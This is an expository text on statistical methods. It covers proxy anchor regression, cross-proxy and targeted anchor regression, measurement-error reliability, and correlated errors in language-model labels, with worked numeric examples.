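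Health and survey researchers already vary an assumed reliability in this way. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* (2026) describes the procedure for a multi-country survey that measures some traits with a single question each. The researchers generally cannot estimate reliability from that survey's data, so they check how much their results depend on the value they assume.

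### Assuming a reliability that is wrong

Oberst and colleagues also simulated a user who simply assumes that ρ is 0.4. They generated data with three anchor variables and three equally reliable proxies, and ran proxy anchor regression at λ = 5. The user therefore takes the minimum of the objective as the worst-case error for shifts up to 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 times the training second moment. They varied the true ρ from 0.05 to 1 and simulated 1,000 datasets of 10,000 observations at each value. Because they knew the whole system, they could compare the user's estimate with the actual worst-case error over the same shifts.

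By the theorem for a single proxy, the objective equals the worst-case error for shifts up to 1 + 5ρ. If the true ρ is below 0.4, this set of shifts is smaller than the user thinks and the estimated worst case is too low, while a true ρ above 0.4 makes the estimate too high. The table below lists the coefficients and minimum values already given for λ = 5 in the running example, alongside the actual worst case.

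| True ρ | b | Estimated worst case | Actual worst case for m up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.84 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 1.77 |
| 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

Oberst and colleagues describe their result in two contradictory ways. In the main text, they write that the estimate is "too conservative" when the true ratio is smaller than 0.4. Discussing the same figure in the appendix, they write that it is too conservative when the true ratio is larger, and that a smaller ratio leads to underestimating the worst case. The appendix is consistent with the theorem. A reader who relied on the main text would think that overrating a proxy makes the estimate too conservative, when it actually makes the predictor look safer than it is.

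Correcting λ with the wrong ρ has a similar effect. The robustness set then extends to 1 + λ × (true ρ)/(assumed ρ), so a user who assumes twice the true reliability gets half the intended extra protection.

### Regression dilution

Statisticians have long known a simpler version of this problem. Berglund (2012), in *Regression dilution bias*, describes how random errors in measuring a risk factor make its association with a disease look weaker than it is. If W = A + u, the slope from regressing any outcome on W is ρ times the slope from regressing it on A, provided u is unrelated to that outcome.

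In proxy anchor regression, the outcome is the residual. With least squares in the running example, the residual's slope on A is 0.5, and with ρ = 0.4 its slope on W is 0.2. The penalty is the squared slope times the variance of the variable used, so it is 0.2² × 2.5 = 0.10 with W and 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 with A, and the ratio is again 0.4. Oberst and colleagues make the same connection, but they want to estimate a worst-case error, while most work on dilution concerns the slope itself.

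Charles Spearman's classical remedy divides an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two variables' reliabilities. The residual needs no correction here, because the predictor has to work with X and Y as recorded. The squared correlation of W and the residual is therefore divided only by W's reliability, ρ, which gives the same result as using λ/ρ. Applying the formula therefore requires knowing ρ, which a single proxy cannot provide.

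*Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (2025) calls it a common misconception that measurement error always weakens an estimate, and points out that the error's impact depends partly on the role of the mismeasured variable. For instance, a researcher might estimate the causal effect of X on Y by regressing Y on X and W, using W to adjust for A. In Oberst and colleagues' example, the coefficient of X would be 0.31. If ρ is 0.1, this is about three times the true effect of 0.10, because a noisy W removes only part of the confounding. With a clean proxy, though, the anchor penalty can only be too small.

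### Outside knowledge that determines ρ

If the variance of the measurement noise is known, so is the reliability:

ρ = 1 − Var(u)/Var(W)

If the noise variance in the example were known to be 4.5, we could calculate that ρ = 0.5 and that the correct b is 0.52. Vollmer and colleagues prove a broader result of this kind for causal effects. A single proxy is enough if it has at least as many dimensions as the confounder, each value of the confounder gives a different noise-free reading, and the noise is additive with a known distribution that meets a mild technical condition.

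Such knowledge is sometimes available. Vollmer and colleagues give the example of the US Census Bureau, which adds noise from a published distribution to its data to protect privacy. The knowledge can also come from having an accurate measurement of A alongside W in some records, because the squared correlation between the two is ρ. Berglund calls a study that collects such data a validity study. A reliability study instead repeats the noisy measurement for some of the participants.

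With a physical instrument, one can also measure the noise directly. Vollmer and colleagues did this with a computer-controlled tunnel of lights and sensors in which the true causal effects are known. They set the confounder to zero and took the remaining variance of the proxy as the noise variance. With this value, their method came close to adjusting for the confounder itself, even when the proxy was noisy. A variant that estimated the noise variance from the main data did about as well when there was little noise, but had larger errors when there was a lot. That variant has no theoretical guarantee, and in a linear Gaussian system none is possible.

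*Estimation of the average treatment effect with variable selection and measurement error* (2023) notes that data from another population help only if the measurement process is comparable in both populations. Because comparability was unclear in its application, the study also includes a sensitivity analysis over assumed reliability ratios.

Even if an instrument has the same noise variance in two populations, its reliability ratio ρ can differ between them, because ρ also depends on the variance of A. Suppose that the noise variance is 1.5 in both populations, but A has variance 4 in the validation study and 1 in the training data. Then ρ is 4/5.5, or 0.73, in the validation study and 1/2.5, or 0.4, in the training data. If λ were set to 5/0.73, the robustness set would reach 3.75 instead of the intended 6. A user should therefore take the noise variance from the validation study and calculate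 ρ from it and the variance of W in the training data.

### What non-Gaussian data can add

The argument from six moments applies only when the covariance matrix contains all the usable information. Kivva and colleagues show that if the hidden variable is not Gaussian, higher moments identify the causal effect with a single proxy. The same calculation yields ρ. Suppose that A has a skewed distribution, and that A, u and the noise in X are fully independent. Then

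E[WX²] = Γβ_X² E[A³] and E[W²X] = Γ²β_X E[A³]

so dividing the first by the second gives β_X/Γ. The covariance of W and X is Γβ_X, and dividing it by β_X/Γ gives Γ², the part of W's variance that comes from A. The reliability is therefore

ρ = cov(W, X) E[W²X] / (Var(W) E[WX²])

If A in the running example is an exponential variable shifted to have mean zero, both third moments are 2, and the formula gives 1 × 2/(2.5 × 2) = 0.4. For symmetric non-Gaussian distributions, fourth or higher moments can replace the third.

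This approach needs stronger assumptions than anchor regression does. For example, if the noise in X has variance 1 + 0.5A, it is still uncorrelated with A and its variance still averages 1, so the guarantee for average noise holds. But E[WX²] rises from 2 to 2.5, and the formula gives ρ = 0.32. When A is close to Gaussian, both third moments are close to zero and their ratio is mostly sampling error. Skewness can therefore be useful for checking an assumed ρ, but it is a weak basis for a guarantee.

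### Bounds from imperfect proxies in causal inference

Researchers who estimate treatment effects have developed bounds that require neither a known noise distribution nor a linear model. In *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables*, Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider a treatment, a nonnegative outcome and one proxy W of an unobserved confounder. They bound the average outcome that the untreated would have had under treatment. W must be independent of the treatment given the confounder. There must also be a nonnegative function of W, which can be unknown, whose average matches the average outcome at every level of the confounder, with or without treatment.

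The untreated group's unknown average then equals the function's average over that group's values of W, and the treated group's average outcome equals the function's average over the treated group's values. The two averages can differ only as much as the distributions of W do. Suppose that the treated group's average outcome is 10, and that 20% of the treated and 40% of the untreated report a low income. The ratio of the untreated proportion to the treated proportion is 0.4/0.2 = 2 for low income and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for higher income. The unknown average therefore lies between 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 and 2 × 10 = 20.

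These bounds still require an assumption about W's reliability, because the condition on the function limits how noisy W can be. If the average outcome is four times as high at one level of the confounder as at another, some value of W must be at least four times as common at the first level as at the second. A very noisy proxy cannot meet this requirement, and nobody can check whether W meets it because the confounder is unobserved. Assuming the condition holds is much like assuming a minimum ρ.

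Liu and Ghassami (2026), in *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error*, apply such bounds to the choice of treatments for individual patients. They prove that treatment effects are not identified when the distribution of the proxy given the confounder is unknown. They also propose a Bayesian method that puts a prior on that distribution and produces an interval for each patient's treatment effect. Choosing a treatment requires only the sign of the effect, so even a wide interval is enough if it excludes zero. A wide interval for ρ is less useful for choosing b, because the correct coefficient changes continuously with ρ, although the changes may be too small to matter within part of the range.

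## How a second proxy restores the full guarantee

Separating signal from measurement noise takes more than a single proxy, but a second noisy measurement of the same factor, A, can make it possible. Suppose the health study has both the income patients reported, W, and an estimate of their income based on their postcode, Z. If the errors in the two measurements have unrelated causes, they do not contribute to the covariance of W and Z, which then comes only from A.

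In the earlier example from Oberst and colleagues, models with a reliability ratio of 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.06 all produced the same moments of X, Y and W. If we add a proxy Z with the same loading as W, the covariance between Z and W is 9, 4.5, 0.9 and 0.54 under these models, respectively. A user who estimates this covariance can therefore tell which coefficient is correct.

### Cross-proxy anchor regression

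Oberst and colleagues build this idea into the penalty, so the user never has to estimate the reliability. Let

W = Γ_W A + u_W, Z = Γ_Z A + u_Z

where W and Z each have as many components as A, and both loading matrices are invertible. The measurement errors u_W and u_Z have mean zero and are uncorrelated with each other, with A and with the noise in X, Y and H. Cross-proxy anchor regression minimises

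E[R(b)²] + λ E[R(b)W'] E[ZW']⁻¹ E[Z R(b)]

This is the single-proxy objective with Z replacing W in two of the four places where W appears. Unlike E[WW'], the matrix E[ZW'] does not contain the variance of the measurement noise.

For every b, and every λ of at least −1, the objective equals the largest expected squared error over all interventions do(A := v) with

E[vv'] ≤ (1 + λ) E[AA']

This is the original guarantee of anchor regression, although A is unrecorded. To prove it, substitute R(b) = s(b)'A + n(b) into the three factors of the penalty. All the noise terms drop out because they are uncorrelated with everything they are multiplied by:

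E[R(b)W'] = s(b)'E[AA']Γ_W'

E[ZW'] = Γ_Z E[AA']Γ_W'

E[Z R(b)] = Γ_Z E[AA']s(b)

The inverse of the second factor is (Γ_W')⁻¹ E[AA']⁻¹ Γ_Z⁻¹. In the product, (Γ_W')⁻¹ cancels the loading in the first factor and Γ_Z⁻¹ cancels the loading in the third. E[AA']⁻¹ cancels one of the two remaining copies of E[AA'], which leaves

s(b)'E[AA']s(b)

This is exactly the penalty that anchor regression computes from A itself, and the rest of the proof is the same as before.

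With one anchor variable of variance 1, the cancellation is easier to see:

(s Γ_W)(s Γ_Z) / (Γ_W Γ_Z) = s²

The two proxies can therefore have different units and different amounts of noise, and the user needs to know neither. With one predictor, setting the derivative to zero gives the best coefficient. Writing κ for λ/E[WZ], it is

b = (E[XY] + κ(E[WX]E[ZY] + E[ZX]E[WY])/2) / (E[X²] + κE[WX]E[ZX])

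### Stacked and crossed proxies

A user with two proxies could also treat them as a single two-dimensional proxy and apply the single-proxy method. In the running example, X and Y are both A plus noise of variance 1. If W and Z are both A plus independent noise of variance 1.5, the options compare as follows at λ = 5.

| Method | Largest m covered | b | Error at m = 1 | Error at m = 6 | Error at m = 20 |
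|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 6.25 |
| One proxy | 3.00 | 0.75 | 1.63 | 1.94 | 2.81 |
| Both proxies, stacked | 3.86 | 0.79 | 1.67 | 1.88 | 2.48 |
| Both proxies, crossed | 6.00 | 0.86 | 1.76 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

Because the two proxies are equally good, stacking them amounts to averaging them. The average has noise variance 0.75 and reliability 1/1.75, or about 0.57, which gives the bound of 3.86. Stacking more proxies would raise the bound slowly, and even reaching 5.7 would take 24 of this quality, whereas crossing removes the effect of the noise entirely with two.

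Stacking has one advantage, which is that its guarantee still holds if the two measurement errors are correlated, while the cross-proxy guarantee does not.

In Oberst and colleagues' simulations, where the assumptions held by construction, the cross-proxy method performed like anchor regression with A recorded.

They also simulated a system in which some predictors are causes of Y and others are effects of Y. The effects, or anti-causal predictors, are often informative but can be unstable under shifts. In this simulation the single-proxy method relied too heavily on them. A smaller system shows why:

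X₁ = noise, Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + A + noise

All variances are 1. X₁ causes Y, and Y and A both affect X₂. The residual slope is −b₂, so the only invariant predictor ignores X₂. For shifts up to m, the error is smallest at b₂ = 1/(m + 2) and b₁ = 1 − b₂. The results below use the same proxies and λ as above.

| Method | b₁ (cause) | b₂ (effect) | Error at m = 1 | Error at m = 6 | Error at m = 20 |
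|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.22 | 2.78 |
| One proxy | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.48 |
| Both proxies, crossed | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| Invariant | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With λ = 5, the single-proxy method gives the anti-causal predictor 60% more weight than the user intended. This worsens predictions only slightly up to m = 6, but the effect grows quickly at larger m.

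### Instrumental variables from repeated measurements

Economists correct for measurement error in a similar way. To estimate how an outcome depends on A, they regress it on one measurement, W, and use the other, Z, as an instrument. That is, they divide the outcome's covariance with Z by the covariance of W and Z. In the running example, this raises the slope of the least squares residual from the diluted 0.2 to 0.5/1 = 0.5, which is its slope on A. The cross-proxy penalty is the product of the two slopes from using each proxy as the instrument for the other, times the covariance of W and Z. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, the same penalty as with A recorded.

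In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) developed techniques of this kind for repeated surveys of Caltech students. They replicated three classic experiments and found that the results changed substantially once they accounted for measurement error.

A slope from such a regression depends on the scale of the measurement. If we rescale W and Z to have variance 1, the instrumental variable slope in the example becomes 0.79, which is too large. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) studies this kind of problem for scores built from many survey items. It splits the items into two halves and finds that the standard instrumental variable estimate over-corrects, but that an adjustment based on the correlation between the halves nearly removes the bias. In the example, W and Z have a correlation of 0.4, and multiplying 0.79 by the square root of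 0.4 gives back 0.5. The penalty needs no such adjustment because the scales cancel.

Two proxies can also identify the causal effect of X on Y, which one proxy could not do in the linear Gaussian model. Liu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-Based Proximal Causal Inference*, describe a two-stage procedure for this, where the unobserved A confounds the effect. The first stage predicts W from X and Z, and the second regresses Y on X and the predicted W. In the running example, X has no effect on Y. The first stage gives the prediction 0.375X + 0.25Z, and the second gives X a coefficient of 0, which is correct. Adjusting for W alone would give 0.375. (Nonlinear versions of this approach use bridge functions, which transform one proxy so that its average stands in for the effect of A.)

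Cross-proxy anchor regression gives the same answer at λ = −1, where the robustness set contains only v = 0. The method can therefore range from removing A's influence to protecting against large shifts in A, as anchor regression does when A is recorded.

Liu and colleagues' method requires that X have no direct effect on W. In the running example, if W also contained 0.2X, the estimated effect would be −0.2 instead of 0. Cross-proxy anchor regression likewise requires proxies free of the noise in X and Y.

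### Shared measurement error

The new assumption is that the two measurement errors are uncorrelated. Suppose instead that they have covariance c, with A of variance 1 and both loadings equal to 1. The covariance of W and Z is then 1 + c, and the penalty is s²/(1 + c). The method behaves as if the user had chosen

λ/(1 + c)

For noise variance 1.5 and λ = 5, the consequences are as follows.

| c | Correlation of errors | Effective λ | b, crossed | Largest m covered, crossed | Largest m covered, stacked |
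|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.33 | 10.00 | 0.92 | 11.00 | 4.33 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 0.86 | 6.00 | 3.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 0.81 | 4.33 | 3.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 2.27 | 0.77 | 3.27 | 3.13 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Positive correlation makes the bound smaller than the user believes. In the last row the proxies are copies of each other, so the second adds nothing. Negative correlation makes the bound larger, so the predictor is more cautious than intended. This could happen if respondents divide a known total between two income questions, so that overstating one amount means understating the other. If c falls below −1 in this example, the covariance of W and Z becomes negative and the objective has no minimum.

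Shared errors are a particular concern when both proxies come from language models. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) had two models, Haiku and Sonnet, score occupations on a cognitive variable and used one model's scores as an instrument for the other's. The estimated coefficient rose from 0.080 with least squares to 0.100 with the instrument, which the paper takes as direct evidence that the scores contain classical measurement error and that the method corrects it. But this assumes that the two models err independently. The paper estimates reliability from the differences between their scores, where any shared error cancels out. In the running example with c = 0.5, the same formula would give a reliability of 0.6 when the true value is 0.4.

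Several studies have found that language models do make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even after controlling for company. Choosing the two best models as proxies may therefore be a mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and that a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model.

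*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' forecast errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.8, the table above gives a bound of 3.27, hardly better than with a single proxy. At 0.2, the bound would be 4.85. Unforeseeable events raise the correlation between forecast errors, so errors in labels for a fixed background factor may be less correlated.

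A second measurement can also share errors with the first because of how the researcher obtained it. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) corrects for errors in variables predicted from text by using a similar document's predicted value as the instrument. This works if the errors in the two predictions are independent. In simulations where a common shock affected both, the corrected estimates retained much of the original bias.

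Two proxies with independent mistakes do not restore the full guarantee if both are the same nonlinear function of A. Suppose A is Gaussian with variance 1, and two annotators label each patient as above (1) or below (−1) average hardship. Each label is the sum of a part that is linear in A and a remainder that is the same for both annotators. If neither makes any mistakes, the labels have covariance 1, of which the linear part contributes only 2/π, or about 0.64. At λ = 5 the bound is therefore 1 + 5 × 0.64, or about 4.2, instead of 6. If each annotator also mislabels a random 10% of patients, the bound is still 4.2, because crossing the proxies removes the effect of the independent mistakes but not of the coarse scale. The problem disappears if A has only two values, since every function of a two-valued variable is linear in it.

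Kernel anchor regression extends anchor regression to nonlinear systems. *Out-of-distribution robustness for multivariate analysis via causal regularisation* (2024) lists it and proxy anchor regression as separate extensions, so a nonlinear relation between A and its proxies remains a separate problem.

### Proxies that measure different components

When A has several components, each proxy must measure all of them. Suppose A consists of income and air quality, W measures only income, and Z measures only air quality. If income and air quality are uncorrelated, W and Z are too, so E[ZW'] is zero and has no inverse.

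If the components are weakly correlated, the inverse exists but the penalty can be badly wrong. Let both have variance 1 and correlation 0.2, and consider a predictor with residual slopes of 1 and −1. Its covariances with the two proxies are 0.8 and −0.8, so the penalty is

0.8 × (−0.8) / 0.2 = −3.2

If A were recorded, it would be 1.6. A negative penalty lowers the objective of a predictor that depends strongly on A, which is the opposite of what the user wants.

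Measuring each component twice, with one measurement in W and the other in Z, restores the full guarantee. In the earlier example with two components, the proxies had reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and no single λ gave equal protection in both directions. With a second proxy for each component, λ = 5 gives a bound of 6 in both directions and makes both coefficients 0.86, as it does when A is recorded.

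The user also has to know how many components A has. If A has one component but W and Z have two each, E[ZW'] has rank one and is not invertible. Its estimate from a finite sample usually is invertible, but only because of sampling error.

### Proxies that barely covary

The theorem concerns exact moments, but in practice the user must invert an estimate of E[ZW']. When the proxies contain little signal, this estimate may be close to zero or have the wrong sign. In the running example, the true covariance of W and Z is 1. With noise variance 1.5 and 400 patients, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.13. If the noise variance is 19, the standard error is about 1, and roughly one sample in six gives a negative estimate. The objective may then have no minimum. An estimate of 0.1 makes the penalty about ten times too large.

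In simulations by Oberst and colleagues, the cross-proxy method produced outliers when the signal was low. Economists call this the weak instrument problem. The single-proxy method avoids it because E[WW'] includes the noise, which keeps it well away from zero. A user should check the confidence interval for the covariance of W and Z before using the cross-proxy method. If the interval includes zero, stacking the proxies gives a smaller robustness set but a more stable predictor.

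Unlike the other problems, this one shrinks with more data. With noise variance 19 and 10,000 patients, the standard error falls to 0.2, and a negative estimated covariance is very unlikely. The effect of shared measurement error on the bound does not depend on sample size.

### What a third proxy can test

With two proxies, the user can detect some contamination by the outcome, which is impossible with one. If A has one component and both proxies are valid, the ratio of a proxy's covariance with Y to its covariance with X must be the same for W and Z. In the running example it is 1 for both. If W contains a 0.2 share of the noise in Y, its ratio becomes 1.2 while Z's stays at 1, and the user can detect the difference with enough data. This check fails if the outcome contaminates both proxies equally, because both ratios are then 1.2. It also cannot detect shared measurement error, since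 neither ratio involves the covariance of W and Z.

A third proxy, V, can sometimes reveal shared error. Under the assumptions, the pairs WZ, WV and ZV all give the same penalty for a given predictor, which is 0.25 for the least squares predictor in the running example. If W and Z share an error with covariance 0.5, their pair gives 0.17 while the other two still give 0.25. But if all three proxies share that error, every pair gives a penalty of 0.17 and a bound of 4.33, so comparing the pairs doesn't reveal the error.

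*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) applied a similar test to people's choices in laboratory tasks, which may be noisy measurements of what they would ideally choose. The study used choices in related tasks as instruments, with three for each problem about dividing money with another person. The corrected estimates were all larger than the least squares estimates, and with one exception the researchers could not reject the instruments' validity. This is reassuring but does not prove that the errors are independent, because a person might be careless or confused in all of the tasks.

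With labels alone, testing independence requires more proxies. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, consider binary labels of an unobserved binary variable. Three labels have eight possible combinations, so their distribution has seven free numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: the frequency of the true category and two error rates for each label. Three labels are therefore generally enough to identify the error rates, but they leave nothing to test. Four labels provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns, leaving six restrictions to test. Egami and Shin warn that passing these tests does not establish independence.

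They also tried their method on real data in which the errors might not have been independent. Three language models labelled 1,412 online complaints in China according to whether they accused prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing. The goal was to estimate this variable's coefficient in a regression, which was −1.04 with expert labels. Using one model's labels at a time and ignoring the errors gave estimates between −1.87 and −0.39, while combining all three gave −0.84. In repeated samples, the combined method's 95% confidence intervals contained the expert value 86% of the time, which is less than the intended 95% but much better than the 15 to 57% for single models.

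Egami and Shin recommend choosing measurements for having different sources of error, not only for accuracy. Models from different families may help, and so may human annotators who cannot see the models' labels, even if the annotators are less accurate. Labels that are likely to share errors can go into one group, since the method requires independence only between groups. The same approach works for cross-proxy anchor regression. With a single anchor variable, a user who has labels from two related models and one human annotator can average the models' labels to form W and use the human's labels as Z. An error the two models share makes W noisier but does not enter the covariance of W and Z, so the bound remains 1 + λ.

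## Aiming at an expected shift, and the test on air pollution data

Anchor regression protects equally against a rise and a fall in A, because its robustness set contains −v whenever it contains v. Users often know which direction to expect. A hospital group that opens a clinic in a poorer district expects lower incomes there, and someone who trains a pollution model on data from autumn to spring knows that summer will be warmer. Oberst and colleagues developed targeted anchor regression to use this knowledge, and tested it on air pollution data alongside the two proxy methods.

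### The targeted objective

Suppose the user expects A to have mean μ_v and covariance matrix Σ_v at deployment. In training, A has mean zero and covariance Σ_A. The predictor is now b'X + b₀, with an intercept b₀, and targeted anchor regression minimises

E[R(b)²] + s(b)'(Σ_v − Σ_A)s(b) + (s(b)'μ_v − b₀)²

If A is recorded, regressing the residual on A gives the residual slope s(b). The objective is the expected squared error at deployment. After the shift, the prediction error is s(b)'v + n(b) − b₀, and its expected square is

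s(b)'Σ_v s(b) + (s(b)'μ_v − b₀)² + E[n(b)²]

The last term is the same as in training, where it equals E[R(b)²] − s(b)'Σ_A s(b). Substituting this gives the objective.

The best intercept is b₀ = s(b)'μ_v, which makes the last term of the objective zero. The coefficients therefore depend on the expected covariance but not on the expected mean, while the intercept depends on both.

In the running example, where X and Y each equal A plus noise of variance 1, suppose A has mean 2 and variance 2 at deployment. The second moment of A is 6, the largest that anchor regression covers at λ = 5. The targeted coefficient is 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67, and the intercept is 2 × (1 − 0.67), also about 0.67. The expected squared errors are as follows.

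| Predictor | b | b₀ | Mean 2, variance 2 (as expected) | Mean 0, variance 1 (no shift) | Mean −2, variance 2 (opposite shift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.50 | 0 | 2.75 | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| Anchor regression, λ = 5 | 0.86 | 0 | 1.86 | 1.76 | 1.86 |
| Targeted | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 3.44 |

The targeted predictor performs best of the three if the user is right about the shift, and worst if A stays the same or moves in the opposite direction.

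If A will have a single known value at deployment, Σ_v is zero. Oberst and colleagues show that the method is then equivalent to ordinary least squares on X and A together, with the known value used for A when predicting. In the example, this gives b₀ = 2, and b = 0 because X is informative about Y only through A.

### An off-centre robustness set

The targeted predictor also minimises the largest expected squared error over a set of shifts. The set contains every v equal to μ_v plus a deviation δ with E[δδ'] ≤ Σ_v. For constant v, the set is an ellipsoid centred on μ_v. In the running example, this is the interval from 0.59 to 3.41, while anchor regression at λ = 5 covers −2.45 to 2.45. For anchor regression to cover 3.41, λ would have to be about 10.7, which would raise its worst-case error to 1.92, compared with 1.67 for the targeted predictor. However, the targeted predictor's interval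 does not contain zero, so its guarantee does not cover the case of no shift.

The two problems have the same solution, but their objectives are not equal everywhere. For a general intercept, the worst-case error exceeds the targeted objective by

2 √(s(b)'Σ_v s(b)) × |s(b)'μ_v − b₀|

because δ can point in whichever direction makes an existing bias worse. At the best intercept there is no bias, and the difference is zero.

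Ordinary anchor regression is the special case with μ_v = 0, Σ_v = (1 + λ)Σ_A and no intercept. Other choices of Σ_v can add protection in one direction without adding it in others. In Londschien's example of common shifts of size 1 along one axis and rare shifts of size 3 along another, setting the two variances in Σ_v to 1 and 9 covers both exactly. Londschien's method takes the shape of the set from the training shifts and keeps it symmetric about zero, so it requires less prior knowledge but can't give more protection in one direction than in its opposite.

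### Targeting with proxies

When A is unrecorded, the user needs the mean and covariance of a proxy at deployment. With W = ΓA + u as before, write μ_W* and Σ_W* for these two quantities and Σ_W for the training covariance. If the measurement noise u has the same distribution in both settings, then

μ_W* = Γμ_v and Σ_W* − Σ_W = Γ(Σ_v − Σ_A)Γ'

The noise variance appears in both covariances, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The user doesn't need individual values of W from deployment. A forecast or published summary is enough if it describes the same measurement.

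The objective also requires the slope of the residual on the noise-free part of W. With one anchor variable and one proxy, regression dilution shrinks this slope to ρ times its correct value, so the mean correction is ρ times what it should be and the variance correction is ρ² times. The variance correction in targeting is therefore more sensitive to noise than the ordinary single-proxy penalty, which shrinks only by ρ. The ordinary penalty multiplies the squared slope by the whole variance of W, which the noise inflates, and this offsets one factor of ρ. Targeting instead uses a difference of variances, which the noise does not inflate.

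With ρ = 0.4 in the running example, the single-proxy version gives b = 0.54 and b₀ = 0.37. Its error under the expected shift is 2.03, compared with 1.67 when A is recorded. The minimum of its objective is only 1.54, so the user would underestimate this error. If only the mean of A shifts, the method keeps the least squares coefficient of 0.5 and multiplies the intercept by ρ, which reduces it from 1 to 0.4 for a shift of 2.

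A user who knows ρ can divide the slope by it, but ρ must be the reliability in the training data. In the example, a validation study at the deployment site would give 2/3.5, or 0.57, and the corrected slope would still be 30% too small. Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction*, analyse this problem for studies of diet and exercise. They prove that a correction taken from another study is unbiased if the true variable has the same variance in both studies, given the other recorded variables. Its mean and the shape of its distribution may differ. They also find that an imperfect correction is usually better than none. In one simulated setting, the variance is 50% higher in the validation study, and by their formula the corrected estimate is about 20% too low, compared with 59% without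 correction.

Two proxies make outside knowledge of ρ unnecessary. Cross-proxy targeted anchor regression computes the slope as

E[R(b)Z'] E[WZ']⁻¹

which uses Z as an instrument for W. If the two measurement errors are uncorrelated, this equals s(b)'Γ⁻¹. The loadings then cancel against those in μ_W* and Σ_W* − Σ_W, and the objective is the same as with A recorded. Oberst and colleagues note that the user needs to know the expected shift in only one of the two proxies.

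### When the measurement noise changes

The cancellation fails if people measure the proxy differently at deployment. Any change in the noise variance then looks like a change in the variance of A. Suppose A does not shift in the running example, and the user applies the cross-proxy version with a training noise variance of 1.5.

| Noise variance of W at deployment | Apparent variance of A | b | Actual error |
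|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 1.63 |
| 1.5 (unchanged) | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −1.00 | 6.00 |

The last row could easily occur in practice. A health researcher might train on incomes that patients reported and take the expected mean and variance for the new district from tax records. Because the records are more accurate than the patients' reports, the predictor does four times worse than least squares. A negative apparent variance at least clearly warns the user, but the other rows give no sign that anything is wrong. A change in the average measurement error matters too. If a new questionnaire overstates income by 1 unit, the user adds an unnecessary 0.5 to the intercept, and the prediction error rises from 1.50 to 1.75.

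A second proxy in training does not prevent this, because the problem is in the deployment figures. But if both proxies are available at deployment, the user can replace Σ_W* − Σ_W with the change in the covariance between W and Z, and multiply it by the slope for W on one side and the slope for Z on the other. Measurement noise does not contribute to that covariance in either setting, as long as the errors remain uncorrelated and the loadings stay the same.

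Changes in measurement are common in medicine. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, give examples such as less precise scales and blood glucose monitors from another manufacturer. Doctors may also measure more carefully once they suspect a disease, which makes the noise depend on the outcome. In the simulations by Luijken and colleagues, such differences could make a clinical model so inaccurate that it might no longer be useful. They studied the predictors X, which a model needs at deployment anyway. Targeting also makes the model vulnerable to changes in how a proxy is measured, when that proxy would otherwise matter only in training. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) warns that a model that works for new patients may still not work under new measurement practices.

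### The cost when the expected shift does not occur

Oberst and colleagues simulated the trade-off with two recorded anchor variables and two predictors. They targeted a shift that doubles the variance of the first anchor variable and raises the mean of the second by 2. For comparison, they ran anchor regression with λ = 4, the smallest value whose robustness set includes this shift. They tested each predictor on data with and without the shift. The errors below are exact, calculated from the matrices in their supplement.

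| Predictor | Shift occurs | No shift |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2.30 | 1.73 |
| Anchor regression, λ = 4 | 2.21 | 2.08 |
| Targeted | 1.92 | 2.33 |

Compared with least squares, targeting lowers the error by 0.38 if the shift occurs and raises it by 0.60 if it does not. Its average error is therefore lower only if the probability of the shift is above about 61%. Anchor regression does not have the lowest average error of the three at any probability of the shift, but it has the lowest error in the worse of the two cases.

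A user who is unsure about the shift can target a distribution for v that includes this uncertainty, since v may be any random variable independent of the noise. In the running example, suppose the shift to mean 2 and variance 2 has a probability of one half. Then v has mean 1 and variance 2.5, which includes the uncertainty about the mean. Targeting these values gives b = 0.71 and b₀ = 0.29, with an error of 1.76 if the shift occurs and 1.67 if it does not. Anchor regression at λ = 5 has a higher error in both cases.

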